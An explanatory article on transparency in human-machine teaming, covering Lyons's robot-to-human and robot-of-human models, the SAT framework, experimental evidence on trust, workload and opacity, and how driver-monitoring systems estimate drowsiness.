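# Robot-to-human and robot-of-human transparency: what a machine tells people about itself and what it shows it knows about them

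## What are the two kinds of transparency, and how do they differ from monitoring?

A machine that shares a task with a person can be transparent in two ways. In robot-to-human transparency, it tells people about its own purpose, current task, reasoning, limits and surroundings. In robot-of-human transparency, it tells people what it has concluded about their attention, fatigue or workload, and about which parts of the task are theirs. Joseph Lyons, then at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, introduced the two terms in *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013). He used "robot" for any system that must operate autonomously in a changing environment under some uncertainty, so the word includes cars and aircraft.

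A car with partial automation, which steers and controls its speed while the driver must keep watching the road, can show both kinds of transparency. On a wet road at night, the dashboard might warn that the camera cannot find the lane markings and that steering assistance may stop. This is robot-to-human transparency, because the car is telling the driver about itself. The dashboard might also report that her eyelids have been closing for longer than usual and that the system rates her as drowsy. This is robot-of-human transparency, because the car is showing her what it has detected about her. If the car measured her eyelids but displayed nothing, it would still be doing human monitoring, which means sensing a person's behaviour or body to judge their state, whether or not the person is told the result.

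### Reliance, trust, situation awareness and workload

Lyons started from the observation that people often rely on machines for the wrong things. Reliance, in this literature, means leaving a task or decision to a machine, and he pointed to major aviation accidents in which misplaced reliance had played a part. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation when the assumptions behind it do not hold, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that could have done the job. A driver who looks at her phone because the steering assistance has worked all week is misusing it. One who permanently switches off automatic braking after one needless stop may be losing a real protection. Lee and See treat reliance as on or off for simplicity, but note that in practice it comes in degrees.

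Few users can understand a complex machine completely. Lee and See argue that when understanding is incomplete, trust guides how much people rely on the machine. Designers therefore want calibrated trust, which matches how well the machine performs in the situation at hand, rather than simply more trust. The driver's trust in her steering assistance may have been right on a dry motorway but too high once rain hid the lane markings, even though the car's software had not changed.

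To notice such a change, she needs situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In the usual account, the human factors researcher Mica Endsley calls these levels perception, comprehension and projection. In the car, she might see that the steering icon has turned grey, understand that the car is no longer following the lane, and expect it to drift at the next bend.

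Workload is the mental effort a task demands, relative to what the person can give. Higher workload tends to reduce situation awareness. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, studied people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. Any kind of transparency can add to workload, because a message takes effort to read. Lyons warned that too much information, or a hard-to-interpret display, could confuse and frustrate users.

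Calibrated trust concerns only the machine's performance, but a person deciding whether to hand over a task must compare the machine with themselves. Mediocre steering assistance may still be better than a driver who is falling asleep, and good assistance may not be worth using if it makes an alert driver inattentive. Information about the machine is therefore not enough, because people do not always judge their own condition well. This is the basic case for a second kind of transparency.

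### Why Lyons widened the idea

Before 2013, researchers mostly used "transparency" to mean explanations of odd behaviour or information about reliability. Lyons reviewed three examples. In 2006, Kim and Hinds treated transparency as the user's understanding of why a robot had done something unexpected. They found that transparency had a greater effect on whom people blamed when the robot had more autonomy. In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands told people how reliable an automated system was at telling friend from foe in combat, which helped them judge when to rely on it. In a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants used an imperfect tool to look for a target in pictures of woodland. Their trust in the tool fluctuated after it made errors, but recovered faster if they had learned why it failed.

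Lyons accepted these findings but objected that researchers had considered each element in isolation, and he argued that a full treatment also had to cover what the machine conveys about the person. The older ideas also leave gaps in what the machine conveys about itself. An explanation of anomalous behaviour helps only after something has surprised the user, and the user cannot tell from an overall reliability figure whether the machine is less reliable in current conditions.

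He also expected operators to go from flying one drone by remote control to supervising several robots at once, in hostile and fast-moving situations and perhaps with lethal force involved. Such a supervisor has to know what each robot is doing and which decisions are still hers, and she may be too busy to notice that she is overloaded.

### The six parts of the model

Lyons divided the information into six "models", his loose term for bodies of knowledge that the system should convey. The intentional, task, analytical and environment models concern the machine and make up robot-to-human transparency. The teamwork and human state models make up robot-of-human transparency. Besides displays and speech, Lyons named training as a way to convey this information. He thought training especially suited the intentional and analytical models, which change little from one mission to the next. His main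 example was a flying search-and-rescue robot. He worked it out in detail only for the task model, but it extends easily to the others.

The intentional model covers why the machine exists and how it will generally behave towards people. Appearance can convey some of this. A cleaning robot can look like a maid, for example, but automation inside a car has no shape of its own to suggest its purpose. Lyons also wanted users to know the machine's broad rules of conduct, which he compared to Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. If a robot can override a human order, people should know beforehand when and why it might do so. The operator of the rescue robot would learn before the first flight that its purpose is to find and report survivors, and that it will, for instance, refuse to descend where its rotors could injure someone.

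With the task model the information becomes specific to the job under way: its steps, the robot's current goal, its progress, its capabilities in this context and its errors. Lyons broke the rescue mission into seven steps:

- identify the location of the emergency
- calculate the best route
- travel there
- search for victims
- check victims for signs of life
- notify emergency personnel
- return to base

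An operator who sees the robot hover over one spot for several minutes cannot tell from this alone whether anything is wrong. The behaviour makes sense if the display shows that the robot is checking for signs of life, but indicates a fault if the robot is supposed to be returning to base. Lyons added a case about capability, in which the robot reports that its sensors detect life signs less reliably in the mountainous terrain it is searching. The operator can then send a different aircraft or a human search party, or let the robot continue and discount its results.

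The analytical model describes the principles the machine uses to turn data into decisions. Lyons imagined a robot that locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this will understand why it matters if someone has compromised the ground sensors, and can take over more of the navigation by hand.

The environment model covers terrain, weather, possible hostility and time pressure. Lyons gave the example of a robot that has to climb because of hostilities in the area. If it also reports that its sensors work less well at the new altitude, its human teammates can lower their trust to match. In the rescue mission, smoke or a storm could force the same climb. Lyons's example overlaps with the mountain case under the task model. He thought the combination of environmental constraints and machine capabilities would be a key aspect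 of the exchange.

Under the teamwork model, the robot should convey which tasks it is responsible for, which belong to the person, and how autonomously it is currently operating. Lyons took the vocabulary for this from a framework that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. It splits work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and it ranks automation from full human control to full autonomy. A rescue display might show that the robot is flying the search pattern and flagging warm shapes, while the operator has to confirm each shape as a victim and call the ambulance. She can then predict what the robot will do without her and what will wait until she acts.

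The teamwork model is hard to assign to either kind of transparency. The robot's level of autonomy is a fact about the robot, and an icon showing that steering assistance is active describes the car at least as much as the driver. Lyons placed the model on the human side because the division of labour also covers what the person is supposed to be doing.

The human state model covers the person's cognitive, emotional and physical condition. Lyons wrote that the robot should "communicate an understanding" of that condition, but most of his examples are actions the robot could take. If it senses overload, it might recommend taking on more of the work while the person recovers. If it senses frustration, anger or fear, it might ask whether the person needs help or more information. If it senses fatigue, it might alert the person or, if safety required it, take control. In the rescue mission, an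 operator with four robots and a backlog of unconfirmed shapes might see a notice that the system rates her workload as high, with an offer to sort the images by urgency. Without the notice, which discloses the system's estimate, she would have to guess the reason for the offer.

A year later, Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, said the human state model "should display relevant metrics related to the human's performance", such as workload, stress and performance trends. They also defined transparency as a method of establishing shared intent and shared awareness between a human and a machine. An estimate that only the machine holds does not create that shared awareness. However, they offered no design for displaying the human state, although they did suggest ways to present other information. For the task model, they proposed a flow diagram that marked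 the current step and could also show who was responsible for each activity. A status board like those in hospitals would show the machine's own condition. A robot that turned up in an unexpected place would briefly explain aloud when and why its mission had changed, and with what result.

### Monitoring, warning and telling

Lyons's examples don't make clear how much a machine must disclose before its monitoring counts as transparency. Four versions of the drowsy driver's car illustrate the possibilities.

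| Case | What happens in the car | What the driver learns of the car's estimate | Transparency about her state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | No sensor observes her | Nothing, as there is no estimate | No |
| Silent monitoring | Software scores her drowsiness and stores the score, or adjusts the assistance without comment | Nothing | No |
| Monitoring that only triggers a warning | A chime sounds when the score passes a limit | That something needs attention, but not what | No |
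| Monitoring whose conclusion is shown | The dashboard reports that the system rates her as drowsy | The estimate itself | Yes |

Warnings are hard to classify, because Lyons listed alerts among the things a robot might do with its knowledge of a tired operator. A workable test is whether the person could say, after the signal, what the machine had concluded about her. A bare chime fails, because an open door or a low tyre could have set it off. A warning that reads "drowsiness detected" passes and belongs in the last row of the table, though it discloses very little. A richer display could also show how strong the sign of drowsiness is, how it has changed over the past hour and the evidence for it.

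A system that only gives warnings also makes silence ambiguous. When there is no chime, the driver may be alert, sunglasses may be blocking the camera, or someone may have switched the function off. A display that shows the current estimate of the driver's alertness, or shows that there is none, removes this doubt.

The table covers only the human state model. A car with no sensor pointed at the driver can still display that watching the road is her job, which is robot-of-human transparency about teamwork.

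Seeing the estimate lets a person act on it or dispute it. A driver who knows that the car has rated her as drowsy can stop for a rest, or can reject the rating because she was squinting into the sun. If the car acts on a rating she cannot see, any change in its behaviour looks arbitrary, and she cannot catch a mistaken rating.

Adaptive automation takes on more or less of a task as the person's state or the situation changes, and it can do this without telling the person what it has estimated about them. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as a sequence of monitoring, estimation and adaptation. The system gathers signals such as heart rate, pupil size and gaze, estimates workload or fatigue from them, and hands tasks over or back when the estimate nears a limit. The researchers' own simulator shows how a system could also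 inform the pilot, since it can display the operator's workload over the previous ten seconds and a projection for the next five. These figures come from a model of 192 possible combinations of subtasks, so they describe the demands of the work and don't measure the individual pilot, but the display is still close to the workload display that Lyons and Havig had asked for.

### Where the terms came from and what became of them

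The idea that a machine should monitor its operator is older than the idea that it should tell the operator what it has inferred. Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, developed principles for human-centred automation. In the version for air traffic controllers printed in HindSight (2014), an air traffic safety magazine, the controller must be able to monitor the automation, the automation must be able to monitor the controller, and each must know the other's intent. The MD-11 airliner, which was entering service when Billings (1991) described it in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, already tried to infer the pilots' intentions in certain phases of flight and adjusted aircraft and engine settings to suit. Such an inference becomes robot-of-human transparency only if the cockpit also shows the crew which intention the system has inferred.

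Lyons drew most directly on Inagaki's *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (2008), which argues that a machine has to "know" its human operator in real time to give help that fits the moment. A driver may misread the traffic or have too little time to act. The machine should then, like a friend, try to work out the driver's condition, what she is trying to do and whether that suits the situation. Inagaki described a driver assistance system that used sensors in the car to make this judgement. It responded in three layers, first helping the driver perceive the traffic, then warning her, then taking control action itself. He also wanted people to understand the machine, through interfaces that let them recognise the automation's intent, reasons and limits.

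Lyons credited Inagaki with discussing "the concept of transparency" in such systems, but Inagaki's paper does not use the word, and the sentence Lyons presents as a quotation is a paraphrase. This error obscures how Lyons changed the idea. Inagaki asked that the machine understand the driver, who experienced that understanding through the system's warnings and interventions. Lyons added the requirement that the machine communicate its understanding.

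Later writers did not always distinguish the two kinds, and many left out robot-of-human transparency. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) reports that researchers still do not agree on a definition of transparency. The definitions it collects concern the robot's own conduct, such as being predictable or explaining its actions.

Others adopted the phrase "bidirectional transparency". In 2014 Chen and colleagues proposed a model of what a machine should disclose to support each level of situation awareness: its current actions and plans, its reasoning, and its projections. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends this model so that human and machine each share their goals, reasoning and projections with the other. In one of its examples, a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad displays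 what it perceives its human teammates to be doing. The paper calls this display, which is robot-of-human transparency in Lyons's sense, an initial step towards bidirectional transparency. The next step planned for the mule is to add controls that let soldiers change its priorities. These controls send information from person to machine, which neither of Lyons's terms covers.

*Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* (Holder, Huang and colleagues, 2021) loosened the link further, although Lyons was a co-author. It defines bi-directional transparency as the ability of both humans and AI agents to get the information they need about the team, understand it and project its implications. A machine that reads its operator's pulse and displays nothing would satisfy the machine's half of that definition. On this point, the paper cites the 2013 paper for physiological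 sensing that makes the machine more aware of the human's state and limits.

The same shift in meaning occurs within a single article, *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer for improved HRI* (Aharony, Krakovski and Edan, 2024). They first restate Lyons's definition, in which the robot communicates its awareness of the human. For their own exercise robot for older adults, however, they use "robot-of-human" to mean that the robot monitors the user's performance, and they add "human-to-robot" for what the user tells the robot. Their robot still discloses some of what it has concluded, such as when it announces after a good set that it is raising the number of repetitions because of the user's success.

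Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, instead distinguish "human awareness", a robot's ability to read people's gaze, intentions and emotions, from "transparency", its ability to make its own goals, decisions and inner workings understandable. A robot that reads faces well is human-aware even if it never mentions the result, and neither term quite covers a robot telling a person that she looks tired.

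## What should a machine tell people about itself, and does telling them help?

Lyons listed what a machine could disclose about itself, but an operator supervising several vehicles cannot read all of it while she works, so designers have to choose what to show. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) offered a way to choose in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (SAT), written for the US Army Research Laboratory. They started from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection) and worked out what an interface would have to show to support each one. Their "agents" are robots or planning programs that act with some independence.

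### The SAT model level by level

Level 1 covers the machine's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Chen and colleagues give the example of FLEX-IT, a prototype control screen for unmanned vehicles. It draws a possible route as a dashed line on a map, and the line becomes solid once the operator confirms the plan. The operator can see where the vehicle will go, but not why the software proposed that route.

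Level 2 supplies the reasons, including the constraints the machine considered. In a design by Kilgore and Voshell, vehicles that can reach the target sooner have larger icons, and vehicles that are poorly equipped for the job have fainter ones. An operator who wonders why the software passed over the nearest vehicle can see from its large but faint icon that it is poorly equipped.

Level 3 covers what the machine expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain these projections are. Rovira and colleagues tested a simple version of this by using green, yellow or red to show how reliable each piece of information behind an automated recommendation was. When the task became demanding, performance dropped less among people who saw these colours than among people who saw the recommendation without them.

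The table applies the three levels to Lyons's search-and-rescue robot, with invented messages that could all appear on one screen.

| SAT level | Matching parts of Lyons's model | What the display could read |
|---|---|---|
| 1: what the machine is doing | Task model (goal, step, progress); the current aim from the intentional model | "Searching the ravine, 40% done. Next: north slope." |
| 2: why | Analytical model; environment model, where conditions limit the options | "Ravine first because a phone signal came from there. Wind rules out the ridge." |
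| 3: what it expects, and how surely | Task model (capability in this context); environment model, where conditions weaken the sensors | "Ravine done in 10 to 15 minutes. Under trees, may miss 3 people in 10." |

The match is loose because SAT describes an interface during a task, so it has no clear place for a machine's general purpose or its rules of conduct, such as when the machine may override an order. Lyons thought that material was better covered in training.

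Each of Endsley's levels depends on the one before it, since people cannot understand a signal they have not perceived. Chen and colleagues did not think levels of transparency depended on each other in this way. They suggested that an operator in an emergency might need only the proposed action and its likely result, without the reasoning.

Level 3 is hard to display well, because people misread probabilities. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same change in odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold improvement. Chen and colleagues suggested ranges or graphics instead of bare numbers, and special training for extreme values. They also advised showing military operators the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. Both framings contain the same facts, so choosing one for its effect on risk-taking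 steers the operator as well as informing her.

The aim of transparency is calibrated trust. Chen and colleagues stressed that they did not expect trust to rise with transparency. If a display shows that a machine is unreliable, the operator should trust it less.

### Explaining errors, stating reliability and assigning blame

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), which Lyons cited, was an early warning that trust can change in the wrong direction. Students searched slides of wooded terrain for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance.

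Lyons took this as evidence that such information helps people calibrate their trust. However, Dzindolet and colleagues reported that trust and reliance rose even when the aid did not warrant them. This makes sense because people can know why an aid makes errors without knowing how often it makes them. For example, a student who learns that the aid sometimes mistakes shadows for soldiers can excuse each mistake she sees, but she still does not know whether the aid is right 60% or 95% of the time.

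Stating the reliability fills that gap, as in the friend-or-foe study by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009). Chen and colleagues cite a similar result by Neyedli and colleagues from the same year, in which an interface that showed the automation's reliability led to more appropriate reliance. The two kinds of disclosure complement each other because the student can use the rate to judge how far to trust the aid in general and the reason to decide which slides to check herself.

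Kim and Hinds (2006) studied a different outcome, blame. Lyons reports that when the robot was more autonomous, transparency led people to blame the robot more and others less. This matters for a team trying to work out what went wrong. But a person can assign blame confidently and still be unable to say what the robot will do next, so we can learn little about calibrated trust from this finding.

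### Choosing between a machine's plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known test of the SAT levels. College students played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles defending a base. For each mission, planning software recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan, and the student chose which to carry out. The first choice was not always right, so always following it was a poor strategy.

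Each student worked with three versions of the display. The simplest showed only the basic plan, the second added the software's reasoning, and the fullest also included its projections and their uncertainty. With the fullest display, students were most likely to accept the recommendation when it was correct and to reject it when it was wrong. They also trusted the software more, took no longer to answer and reported no higher workload.

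The fullest version added both projections and uncertainty, so the experiment could not show which had helped. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes how Stowers and colleagues repeated it with the two separated and the screen rearranged. Performance was again best when the display showed everything, including uncertainty, and workload still did not rise. But this time students took longer to respond as the display became fuller. The delay may not matter when someone is planning a patrol, but it could when two aircraft are converging.

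### Performance, trust, situation awareness and workload

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), covers 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, selected from 1,714 search results up to January 2021. About half of the experiments were military. In six experiments people judged a machine's proposals, in five they supervised it and could step in, and in six they only watched.

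The reviewers could not calculate an average effect across the studies, because several reported too few statistics. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts. Every experiment compared less information with more, so it is hard to tell whether people benefit from a particular kind of information, or whether an operator in a hurry could do without the machine's reasoning.

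Transparency improved performance most clearly when people judged a machine's proposals. In three experiments, people with more transparent displays accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones. Results for speed were mixed. When people only watched the machine, there was little performance to measure.

The most realistic evidence on supervision comes from three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed nuclear plant operators. In two of them, the control room displayed the automation's activity next to the components it controlled, or announced it aloud. Operators responded faster to upsets and noticed more deviations. In the other, one automated system ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate screens showed its activity. The screens brought no benefit, and operators detected fewer deviations with them than without. The reviewers suggest that operators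 struggled to watch the plant and the automation at once, and that the extra screens distracted them. The same kind of information can therefore help or harm depending on where it appears.

Several separate experiments measured trust, which the review did not cover. Trust rose with transparency in both experiments on vehicle plans. In a study by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants monitoring the simulated robotic mule trusted it most when it displayed its actions, reasons and projections. Adding information about uncertainty made no significant difference. But these results are mostly ratings of how much people trust the machine, and more trust is an improvement only if the machine deserves it. The experiments on vehicle plans are more persuasive than most because they also counted how often people rejected bad advice.

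Nine of the 17 experiments in the review measured situation awareness, and each found either an improvement or no effect. Selkowitz and colleagues showed each participant four versions of the mule's display. The first showed its surroundings, location, goal and resources. The second added the main reason for its behaviour, such as saving time, the third added its predicted arrival and use of resources, and the fourth added its uncertainty. Participants understood the mule's reasoning and predicted its future state better with the third version than with the second. The effects were modest, with the display accounting for around 6% of the variation in scores.

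Workload rose in only two of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. In one, people's eyes rested longer on a fuller display, and in the other they had more text to read. In the others, workload stayed the same or fell. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* explains why transparency can raise or lower workload. A robot that reports what is causing an abnormality on the road saves people from guessing, while a long account of its decision gives them more to process. Outside the review, Helldin and colleagues found that information about a sensor's accuracy and uncertainty improved trust and target classification, but people took longer to decide and had a higher workload.

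Research with professional users has since provided some support. van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The 16 traffic situations had two levels of complexity, and the display had four levels of transparency. In the dissertation that includes this work, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe reports effects on situation awareness and task performance but none on workload.

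A more recent example comes from meat processing, where a robot arm may cut a carcass beside human workers. Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing*, built a screen that shows each planned cut, which the worker can correct by dragging it. After a cut, an LED interface signals how uncertain the robot is about whether the cut succeeded. The robot cannot see bones inside the meat, so it uses an indirect sign: a knife that hits bone tends to drag the meat along. Software measures the average distance *d* that the corners of a box drawn around the meat have moved, and converts it into an uncertainty score between 0 and 1:

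uncertainty = tanh(β*d*)

The designers choose β, and a larger value makes the score rise faster for the same movement. The displayed score reflects uncertainty only indirectly, through the meat's movement, so it stays low if a cut goes wrong without moving the meat.

Twenty experts in robotics and meat processing preferred the system to standard alternatives and were less hesitant about working with robot arms after the demonstration. But the system also had safety features, such as a camera that stops the arm when a hand comes near, so the survey doesn't show that transparency alone caused these responses. The experts' preference also doesn't show that workers would catch more bad cuts.

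### When more detail makes people worse

Wright and colleagues found that adding a single detail to an explanation could cancel its benefit. Their participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with help from RoboLeader, a planning program that recommended route changes. Earlier versions of the program had reduced workload, but when it had a lot of autonomy, people became complacent and accepted its advice without checking it.

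The researchers compared three kinds of message. The first only recommended a new route, the second added a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and the third also stated how old the information was, for example one hour. In the first experiment, participants had information about their original route but not the alternative. Giving a reason reduced complacency and improved their choice of route without adding to their perceived workload. When the message also gave the age of the information, participants performed about as poorly as with no reason, and they said they trusted the program more.

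The age of a report is relevant, since fog may clear in an hour. But the message gave no guidance on what to conclude from the age, and the researchers thought participants might have found it ambiguous. In their second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Explanations then helped little, and they made people who had described themselves as prone to complacency perform worse. Someone who can already compare the routes needs the program's reasons less, and may be tempted to accept them instead of making her own comparison.

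This is a case only against indiscriminate disclosure, since a short, relevant reason helped in the first experiment. It also shows why designers cannot set one level of detail for all users, as the right amount depends on what each user already knows and how readily they defer to the machine.

### A game in which the robot should not reveal itself

*Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) makes the more radical argument that a robot should sometimes reveal nothing about its abilities, even to a partner who wants the same result. Losey also worked on the meat-processing robot, so the argument does not come from an opponent of transparency.

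They model the work as a game between one person and one robot. Both receive the same reward, and both know what earns it. The robot has a fixed type, such as "capable" or "confused", which only the robot knows. The person knows how common each type is. They act at the same moment, for a set number of steps, and the person learns about the robot only from its movements. After each one she updates her belief *b* that the robot is of type θ:

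new *b*(θ) ∝ old *b*(θ) × P(action | situation, θ)

In words, she shifts her belief towards whichever type was more likely to make that move. The solution assumes that she then acts rationally, and finds the combination of actions with the highest expected reward from the current situation and belief:

V(*s*, *b*) = r(*s*) + max Σ *b*(θ) × V(next *s*, next *b*)

Here V is the value of being in situation *s* with belief *b*, and r is the immediate reward. The sum averages over the possible types of robot, weighting each by how likely the person thinks it is. The calculation includes her next belief, so the solution accounts for anything the robot could gain by teaching her its type. Sagheb and colleagues call a robot opaque if she ends with the same belief whichever type it is.

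In their simplest example, the person and the robot move together along a line from 0 to 2. A near block at 0 is worth 1 point, a far block at 2 is worth 2, and stopping anywhere else earns nothing. At each of five steps, the person can move the pair 0.2 in either direction or do nothing. A capable robot can add 0.1 in either direction, but a confused one can only move 0.1 towards the near block. They start at 0.6, and the person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

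The sums for three possible plans show what is at stake:

| Plan | Points if capable | Points if confused | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both head for the near block | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| The person heads for the far block throughout | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The person makes one move towards the far block, learns the type at once, then picks the best block | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

Revealing the robot's type would be worthwhile if one move were enough to identify it, but the person in the example learns gradually. Suppose one move by a capable robot towards the far block raises her belief only from 20% to 40%. She then expects 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points from continuing towards that block and a certain 1 point from the near block, so she turns back and the demonstration achieves nothing. The solution is for both types of robot to head for the near block from the start, so she learns nothing about which type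 she has.

Simulations showed the same pattern more generally. Withholding the robot's type was optimal from more starting points when the interaction was short or the person learned slowly. In very short tasks, withholding could be optimal even with an ideal learner who recognised the type as soon as the two robots behaved differently.

Sagheb and colleagues then ran two studies with people. Online, 30 participants shared control of a simulated car for three steps at a time while passing, turning or parking. Overall, they scored higher with an opaque partner than with one whose program rewarded revealing its type. In the laboratory, 13 people built towers of blocks with a robot arm. They identified its type 75% of the time when it was transparent and 48% when it was opaque, which is no better than guessing. Yet they scored higher with the opaque robot. Participants showed no clear preference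 for one kind of partner in either study.

The tower task favoured the opaque robot. The team gained half a point for each pair of matching blocks and lost half a point for each mismatch. The opaque robot chose the same block whatever its type, which may have made its choices easier to match. The transparent robot had to vary its choice to reveal its type, which may have made its next move harder to guess.

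Not much of this carries over to safety-critical work. In the game, the robot can communicate only by moving, which takes time away from the task. A screen, a light or a training session before the shift can convey the same fact without diverting the robot. The robot's type also stays fixed throughout the game, whereas an operator of real automation most needs to know when its abilities have changed, for instance because rain has covered a camera. Finally, the solution maximises average reward, while safety often depends on rare cases in which a person has to take over.

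The score also leaves out possible harm to later collaboration. In the block example, the person finishes believing there is no chance that the robot is capable, even when it is. This does no harm if they never work together again, but if they meet the next day, she starts with a false idea of what the robot can do. Sagheb and colleagues themselves recommend transparency for long collaborations. They also caution that people driving real cars would probably have behaved more conservatively than their online participants.

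The argument does apply when explaining would delay an urgent action. A car braking to avoid a pedestrian should not brake more slowly to make its intentions clearer. It can explain afterwards, and the driver can learn beforehand that it brakes like this.

### Feeling informed and predicting correctly

Researchers have to measure what people have understood to find out whether any of these disclosures work, and many do this by asking them. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* offers a standard questionnaire for this, TOROS, in English, German and Italian. Its developers began with 64 statements about how well a robot explains itself, how easily people can read its behaviour, how predictable it is, and whether all this helps them form a mental picture of how it works. People rate their agreement with each statement on a seven-point scale.

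In the first test, 322 people each saw one of eight illustrated versions of a scene in which a robot heads for its charging station. The versions varied in how explainable, legible and predictable the robot's behaviour was. The developers then used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer in similar ways, and removed weak or redundant statements. The remaining 26 fell into three groups: illegibility, explainability and predictability. Forming a mental picture did not emerge as a separate group. Across all stages, 1,223 people took part.

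TOROS makes studies easier to compare, but it measures how transparent people think a robot is. Someone can strongly agree that a robot is predictable and still be wrong about where it will go next. A robot that gives fluent but false explanations might score well, at least until its behaviour contradicts them.

The same problem affects measures of situation awareness. People answer factual questions about the situation in one measure, SAGAT, and rate their own awareness in another, SART. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, greater transparency improved SAGAT results but not SART ratings. The reviewers suggest that SART may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

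Decisions are a more direct test. Chen and colleagues distinguish four main outcomes: accepting correct advice, rejecting correct advice (disuse), accepting wrong advice (misuse) and rejecting wrong advice. Suppose a machine proposes 100 plans, of which 80 are good. An operator who accepts them all makes 80 correct decisions. A second operator accepts 68 of the good plans and rejects 16 of the bad ones, making 84 correct decisions. Their totals are close, but the first accepts all 20 bad plans and the second accepts only 4. A study that reports only overall accuracy, or only trust, would miss most of this difference.

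Even a direct test of understanding depends on what people have to predict. In the tower-building study, participants could not tell whether the opaque robot was capable, but they may have found its next move easier to anticipate. Knowing the next move was enough for stacking six blocks. A supervisor who may have to take over also needs to know what the robot cannot do, so a test of her understanding should include situations where it fails.

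## How does a machine judge a person's state, and how often is it wrong?

No sensor measures attention or fatigue directly. A machine measures something physical, such as the gap between a driver's eyelids, and infers her condition from it. The result is a state estimate, which is the machine's judgement of a person's attention, fatigue, workload, emotion or intent. A system that checks for drowsiness with a camera reaches its estimate in five steps:

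1. The sensor, a camera facing the driver, films her face.
2. The video is the signal, and software finds the outlines of her eyes in it.
3. From the outlines, the software calculates a feature, a number that summarises what matters in the signal, such as how far her eyes are open.
4. A threshold or a classifier turns the feature into a category. A threshold is a fixed limit, while a classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples which features go with which state.
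5. The category, such as "drowsy", is the state estimate.

An error at any step carries through to the last one. If the car then tells the driver its estimate, it passes the error on to her.

One common feature is the eye aspect ratio. The software marks six points around the eye and measures its height at two places, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and its width, *w*:

eye aspect ratio = (*h*₁ + *h*₂) / 2*w*

An eye that is 30 mm wide and 9 mm high at both measuring points has a height-to-width ratio of 0.30, and the ratio falls towards zero as the lids close. In *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*, Ajayi, Kurien and colleagues (2026) counted an eye as closed when the ratio fell below 0.21. A closed eye in a single video frame may only be a blink, so many systems use PERCLOS (percentage of eyelid closure), the share of a period, often a minute,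 in which the lids cover most of the eye, usually at least 80% of the pupil. A driver whose eyes are that far closed for 9 seconds in a minute has a PERCLOS of 15%.

Fixed limits work badly because some people's eyes open wider than others'. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, expects monitoring systems to work for drivers whose eyes open anywhere from 6 to 12 mm when they are alert (*Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol*, 2026). If an alert driver's eyes were 30 mm wide and opened 6 mm, their ratio would be 0.20, and a limit of 0.21 would count them as closed all the time. In *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification*, Ersoy, Tatar and colleagues (2026) set the limits for each driver before she set off, which improved accuracy by 2–3%. Their neural network recognised the state of the eyes with 99.1% accuracy.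 That figure covers only the third and fourth steps, not whether the driver is sleepy, since she can shut her eyes against dust or be very sleepy with them open.

### What each signal can and cannot indicate

Every signal in common use has several possible causes.

| Signal | State it may indicate | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze and head position | Distraction, or an intention to change lanes | Checking a mirror or the speedometer; glasses that confuse the eye tracker |
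| Eyelid closure | Drowsiness or sleep | Bright sun, looking down, naturally narrow eyes |
| Steering and pedal use | Drowsiness or distraction | Wind, bends, city traffic, personal driving style |
| Heart rate | Drowsiness or high workload | Exercise, stress, caffeine, illness |
| Brain signals | Drowsiness or high workload | Blinks, muscle movement, differences between people |
| Skin temperature at the nose | High workload | Tension, cold air |
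| Posture | Readiness to brake, or reaching for something | Shifting to get comfortable |

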